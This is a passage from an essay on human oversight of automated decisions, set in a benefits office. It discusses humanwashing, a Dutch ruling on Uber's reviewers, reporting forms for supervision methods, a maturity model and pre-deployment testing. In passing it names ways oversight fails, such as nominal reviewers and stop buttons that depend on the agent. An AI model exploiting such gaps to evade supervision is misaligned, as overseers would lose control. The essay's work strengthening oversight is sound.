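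These cases show that it happens, but not how often. They also don't rule out that some people deserve blame. A clerk who had half an hour for a claim, the original payslips and full authority to change the decision is responsible for ignoring an obvious error, whereas a clerk who had 14 seconds and a summary has little role beyond signing.

Legal penalties usually fall on the organisation rather than the clerk, as GDPR fines do, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires the office to give its overseers support and authority. But an office that pays a fine can still dismiss the clerk who signed. Making the office clearly responsible therefore helps claimants more than it helps staff. To protect the clerk, the office would need to record how much time and information the clerk had for each decision, because those records would show whether the clerk could realistically have been expected to catch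 the error.

### Humanwashing

A nominal reviewer can also be useful to an organisation before anything goes wrong. Wilson and colleagues define humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, as language that presents a system in the best possible light without disclosing its possible downsides. An organisation can offer reassurance by saying "a human is always in the loop" without saying what that person sees or whether they ever change a decision.

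They also dispute the assumption that adding a person improves a system. They cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Having a "human in the loop" is therefore not evidence of quality by itself, although the analysis doesn't mean that the combination was worse than a person working alone.

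Wilson and colleagues argue from incentives and language, and don't document a company that did this. A Dutch case comes close. Uber had deactivated several drivers for suspected fraud and maintained that its employees took part in the decisions. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic, so the drivers could rely on their rights concerning automated decisions. (This case is separate from the 2026 fine.)

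The ruling shows that a company can point to human reviewers and fail to prove that they mattered. It doesn't show that Uber employed them to avoid the GDPR. The drivers also had to go to court to find out whether the reviewers mattered, and few benefits claimants could afford that. A benefits office could make this easier to check by publishing how many decisions each clerk handles a day and how many they change.

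### Should the definitions converge?

There are good reasons for rules to differ. A ship's captain facing missiles has seconds to act, whereas a benefits office has days, so a rule that suited one would be too slow or too lax for the other. Researchers could also learn from the differences. Canada requires a person to decide serious cases, while Colorado offers a review afterwards, and in a few years researchers could compare how many wrong decisions went uncorrected under each. Governments would need to publish comparable results, but Canadian departments have so far published few of their impact assessments.

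A further argument is that vague wording makes agreement possible. A binding right to human review might have kept some countries out of the Council of Europe's convention. But vague wording can also hide disagreement, as it may have done in Shenzhen.

One argument for common definitions is that the benefits claimant who reads that the office's agent is "subject to human oversight" can't tell whether anyone will look at the claim. Manheim and Homewood warn that ambiguous terms could undermine efforts to design and evaluate supervised systems. Common definitions would also make it easier for companies to build one product for all their markets.

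Much of this conflict disappears if countries share definitions but keep different duties, just as they can all measure speed in kilometres per hour and set different speed limits. The AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention already closely follow the OECD's definition of an AI system, yet they require quite different things. Duties can reasonably differ because risks differ and because experiments are valuable, and those experiments are easier to compare when everyone uses the same terms.

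The need for agreement is a better argument for vague wording, at least in treaties, but it is weak for a law that an inspector has to apply to a benefits office. The main danger of common definitions is settling them too early. For example, a definition written for credit scores would probably not have covered the letters an AI agent sends while carrying out a task.

### Reporting in seven fields

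Manheim and Homewood propose that organisations describe each method of supervision in a standard form. For the supervisor's stop button, the benefits office might fill it in like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Stop button |
| Timing and type | During operation; human control |
| Risks it reduces | The agent repeats one mistake across many claims |
| Human involvement | A trained supervisor responds to alerts |
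| Conditions for it to work | The stop doesn't rely on the agent, and the supervisor has independent records |
| How it can fail | Nobody notices the mistake, or the decisions have already taken effect |
| Review | A test every month, and a reassessment if the agent's work changes |

The last field matters because oversight can stop working when a system is used differently. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over in heavy rain. This oversight fails if the car is carrying only children.

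To fill in the form, the office would have to admit that a stop button doesn't help an individual family with an unusual mistake in its file. Outsiders could also use the form to compare offices without first agreeing on what "oversight" means. Sometimes the accurate entry would be that no supervision is needed because the risk is small, or that no amount of supervision would be enough. In the second case, the office shouldn't use the agent for that task.

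Manheim and Homewood also suggest a simple measure, which multiplies three rates:

coverage × detection × remediation

Suppose the agent makes 20 mistakes a day, 12 of them in refusals, and clerks check only refusals. Coverage is then 60%. If the clerks notice half of those 12 mistakes and the office corrects 90% of the ones they notice, supervision fixes 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 27% of all mistakes, or about five a day. The measure leaves out correct decisions that clerks wrongly overturn, so the office would have to count those separately.

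### Five levels of maturity

The maturity model, adapted from one by Microsoft, grades how well an organisation supervises its AI. At level 1, the organisation has not defined the risks and publishes nothing about its controls. Manheim and Homewood say people should regard this as "safety-washing". At level 2, it publicises measures that miss important risks. An office that advertised its clerks but had never considered evictions would be at level 2.

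An organisation at level 3 correctly and publicly matches risks to methods, but has no full process for monitoring all the important risks. At level 4, it also weighs trade-offs and documents its measures, though only for some stages of the system's life or without continuous monitoring. Level 5 requires measures for all appropriate risks, including those that others have disclosed in similar systems. The organisation must publish these measures before using the system, even internally, and keep monitoring for new risks.

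The model would mainly help the benefits office when it buys software. The office could require suppliers to reach level 4 and ask an outside auditor to confirm it. But the levels mostly grade planning and disclosure, so an office could document everything well and still employ clerks who miss half the errors. A high level would therefore be a reason to look at the results, but it couldn't replace them.

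### Naming the person's role in the law

Legislatures could also replace "human oversight" with a statement of what the person must be able to do. A law might provide that no refusal takes effect until an official approves it, or that a named official must be able to halt the agent at any time. The benefits office would then know that the first rule requires design A for refusals, while the second allows design B.

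Such wording would have prevented much of the uncertainty about Article 14. It would also prevent a software update from changing "approve" to "object within ten minutes", because the office would then be breaking the law. The law would also have to give the official enough time and access to the records, because the wording alone wouldn't make the official good at the job.

A precise rule can also become outdated. For example, a rule that a person must approve every action would be impractical for an AI agent. The statute should therefore set out the oversight role, while details such as minimum review times could go in regulations, which a minister can change more quickly.

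### Evidence before use

The remaining proposal is to make organisations show that oversight works before they rely on it, as Green recommends for public bodies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers what a regulator could check. A checklist of questions, such as whether the overseer can stop the system, would be straightforward. But it may fall short of the Act's goal of reducing risk, and it has no natural end, since it could go on to specify the overseer's skills, the length of a shift and how often to repeat the assessment.

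Testing gives more direct evidence. Langer and colleagues describe a seminar where a working group proposed comparing a system's performance with and without oversight, and using measures such as overseers' workload and the time they take to resolve a problem. Participants also planned software to make oversight testable.

The benefits office would have to run such a test before launch and repeat it after a major update. If clerks made the results worse, the office could move them to appeals or unclear cases. If the law required a person to make the final decision anyway, the office would have to improve the clerks' working conditions or decide those claims without the agent.

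Someone would also have to decide how much oversight is "sufficient". A second working group concluded that this requires a normative judgment, because legal criteria alone can't set the threshold. Suppose clerks reduced wrongful refusals from 20 a day to 12 but introduced 15 wrongful payments. A test can establish those numbers, but a minister or parliament has to decide whether they are good enough.
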